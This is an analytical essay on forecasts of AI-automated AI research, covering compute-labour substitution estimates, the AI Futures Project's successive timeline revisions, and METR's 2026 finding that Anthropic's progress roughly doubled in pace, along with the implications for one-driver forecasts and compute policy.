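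Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed with the relative prices of the two. In their baseline analysis, companies used much more compute per researcher as compute became cheaper, which implies that the two are good substitutes. In a second analysis, they assumed that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that an experiment became more expensive even as each operation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the same data imply that labour and compute are strong complements.

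The disagreement is about what counts as a useful experiment, and a larger sample of companies would not settle it. Researchers can run many more experiments as chips improve if they can learn what they need from small models, but a thousand extra AI colleagues would help them little if they must test their ideas at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms help more at larger scale, which is a reason to take the need for full-scale tests seriously, though many other improvements work about equally well in small models.

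FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed to *AI 2027*, said in 2025 that it expected the scenario's developments to come much later than the scenario had them, partly because real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years to produce results. More AI researchers can run experiments in parallel, but they can't necessarily speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the one before.

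### How the coding forecasts moved

The April 2025 model behind *AI 2027* forecast when AI would reach Superhuman Coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than Automated Coder. With Lifland's median settings, it gave January 2027 if horizon doublings became easier over time and September 2028 if they did not. The December 2025 model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference between January 2027 and December 2031.

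| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it can do all coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments included as an input | 1 year |

Only about seven months of the total came from an observation, which was that the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected. The two-year item came largely from correcting the older model, which had assumed that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. With diminishing returns, the doubling raises growth only for a while. If *r* is 0.95, efficiency rises to 1.9 times its old path and then grows at its old rate. If efficiency triples each year, that puts it about seven months ahead. A bug in how the older model interpolated the speed-up added to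 the error.

These corrections were reasonable, but the forecasts began moving earlier again almost immediately. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The time horizon was doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

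Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added two ways to set the requirement. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's programmers. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

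This too is a one-driver forecast, and it depends on a starting level of uplift that nobody knows well. Kokotajlo considered 1.04, the low end of a METR study, roughly a lower bound on current uplift. Starting there would add almost two years to the forecast. Employees at Anthropic had reported an increase in uplift from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but they probably overestimated the benefit.

The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods all gave similar dates. This made the authors somewhat more confident, but they acknowledged that they might have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. Their largest surprise came soon after the methods agreed.

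### What METR found at Anthropic

METR investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a passage that Zvi quotes, METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

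METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this estimate is very uncertain. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them, speeding up their work, and made few contributions entirely on its own.

Unreleased models account for part of the result. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given an estimate of 1.7 for the acceleration, and METR's central estimate from benchmark scores rose to 1.9 when METR included newer internal models.

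Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity is different from company-wide progress. As a rough calculation, suppose half of capability growth comes from efficiency, research effort depends on labour with an exponent of 0.55, and progress in efficiency is proportional to effort in the short run. Making labour 12 times as productive then multiplies research effort by 3.9 and overall progress by about 2.5. Under the same assumptions, speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires labour to become almost five times as productive.

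Code output is another indirect measure. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before coding agents, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. If AI writes longer or less valuable code, the eightfold figure is the wrong starting point for that calculation.

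METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

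Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the company's redactions, which removed most of the key evidence, make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

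### The case for weaker feedback

Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop was weak. Naam's later comparison of benchmark trends with companies' own usage data is consistent with that estimate. It found that the length of task OpenAI's agents completed with 80% reliability barely grew between June and October. If agents often fail on tasks longer than a quarter of an hour, people must keep checking the agents' work, which limits how much agents can speed up research.

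METR's main measurement does not directly contradict this. It shows that benchmark scores rose faster, but the strength of the feedback depends on how much AI contributed to the rise. Naam's evidence is about that contribution, but it comes mostly from other companies and from models that may be weaker than Anthropic's best internal ones. METR's evidence does come from Anthropic, though outsiders cannot see most of it.

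The timing of the acceleration is also consistent with other causes. Epoch AI fitted several curves to public data and compared how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. One was a hyperbola, which steepens continuously, as progress would under runaway feedback. Two separate straight lines did best on three of the four measures. That fits the arrival of reasoning models better than a gradually strengthening feedback loop, although the analysis could not include Anthropic's unreleased models.

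The size of the feedback depends heavily on how much of the speedup is due to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, the factor is less than 1.45. Both figures are consistent with substantial help from AI, but only the first would have astonished the people who model this feedback.

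### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the 1.7 figure from METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August the group had judged that the world was moving at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but it now put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of that scenario.

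All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They separately give a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. A system that can do all AI research must also be able to do the coding, but neither forecast is a revised date for the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
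| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | January 2027 or September 2028 (Lifland's settings) |
| December 2025 | Superhuman Coder | December 2031 (Lifland's settings) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
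| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The new forecast relies heavily on simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste along a straight line puts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is treated. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. None of these extrapolations accounts for further automation speeding up the trend.

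They also kept the AI Futures Model but discarded every simulation that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The remaining simulations have a median of February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later because this excluded many of the fastest simulations.

Filtering simulations makes the forecast very sensitive to METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one in 25 simulations pass the filter, and those that do have combinations of parameters that no one had considered likely in August. Filtering this way also means treating METR's estimate of 1.7 as a measured fact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. A lower figure would bring back many of the slower simulations.

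In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Zvi also thinks many forecasters were correcting for not having believed what AI companies had been reporting. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

### What the revisions say about accuracy

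Nobody can check the forecast dates yet, because none of these milestones has arrived. The closest available test is the forecast speed-up, and the model did badly on it if METR's estimate is right. More detail did not make the model more accurate. Its developers fixed real mistakes in the April 2025 version, but that cruder version's dates now look closer to what the developers expect.

That could be luck, because the old model overstated the effect of partial automation and something else may have produced a similar acceleration. The authors listed possible causes of the newer model's failure in November but could not decide between them. They had said from the start that only some of its parameters rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. A model with many guessed parameters can represent the right mechanism and still predict less accurately than a fitted line.

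Such a model does have an advantage in predicting what would happen under a different policy. In August, the authors began to simulate the leading developer's training runs explicitly, partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

However, the answers depend on the same uncertain quantities. A model in which AI labour grows at a fixed rate regardless of compute implies that limiting compute has a fairly small effect. But AI researchers run on chips, and their quality depends on algorithms that other AI researchers improve. When *rθ* is below 1, halving compute growth eventually halves the growth of both AI labour and algorithms, and so the pace of progress. When *rθ* is above 1, algorithmic efficiency can keep accelerating even with no new chips.

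A government considering a limit on compute would therefore learn more from running the model across the plausible range of *r* and *θ* than from its median result. Those runs could show whether the policy works only when labour and compute are strong complements, which is more useful to know than a precise estimate of the delay. If the policy does depend on this, Whitfill and Wu's two estimates show that nobody can yet rely on it.

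### Which one-driver forecasts feedback breaks

A calendar forecast fails when AI's help with research grows fast enough to change the trend's slope. In one year, Anthropic made roughly as much progress as it would have made in two at its old rate, so a forecast for its models that extended the old slope from October 2025 would have been a year behind by October 2026. Refitting the line to recent data corrects the level and the slope, but only while the speedup stays the same size.

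Forecasts based on physical training compute also missed this change, since METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. These forecasts can become accurate again if *rθ* stays below 1, because efficiency growth then settles at a new, higher multiple of compute growth. With *r* at 0.95 and *θ* at 0.55, efficiency would eventually grow twice as fast as compute. A line fitted after the transition would have a steeper slope that includes the effect of the feedback, so the forecaster would not need to add another driver.

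Effective compute captures past feedback from AI-assisted research, because better algorithms raise measured efficiency whether people or machines invented them. But a forecaster who assumes that efficiency will keep tripling each year excludes further acceleration, just as one who extends a trend over calendar time does.

This error, measured in years, is larger for more distant milestones. If a capability needs 100 times today's effective compute and effective compute grows 12 times a year, the wait is 1.9 years. Growth at 1.7 times that logarithmic rate shortens it to 1.1 years. For a capability that needs ten billion times as much, the same change cuts the wait from 9.3 years to 5.5. If *rθ* passes 1, the 9.3-year forecast could be wrong by far more than that, even if the model behind it fit earlier years well.
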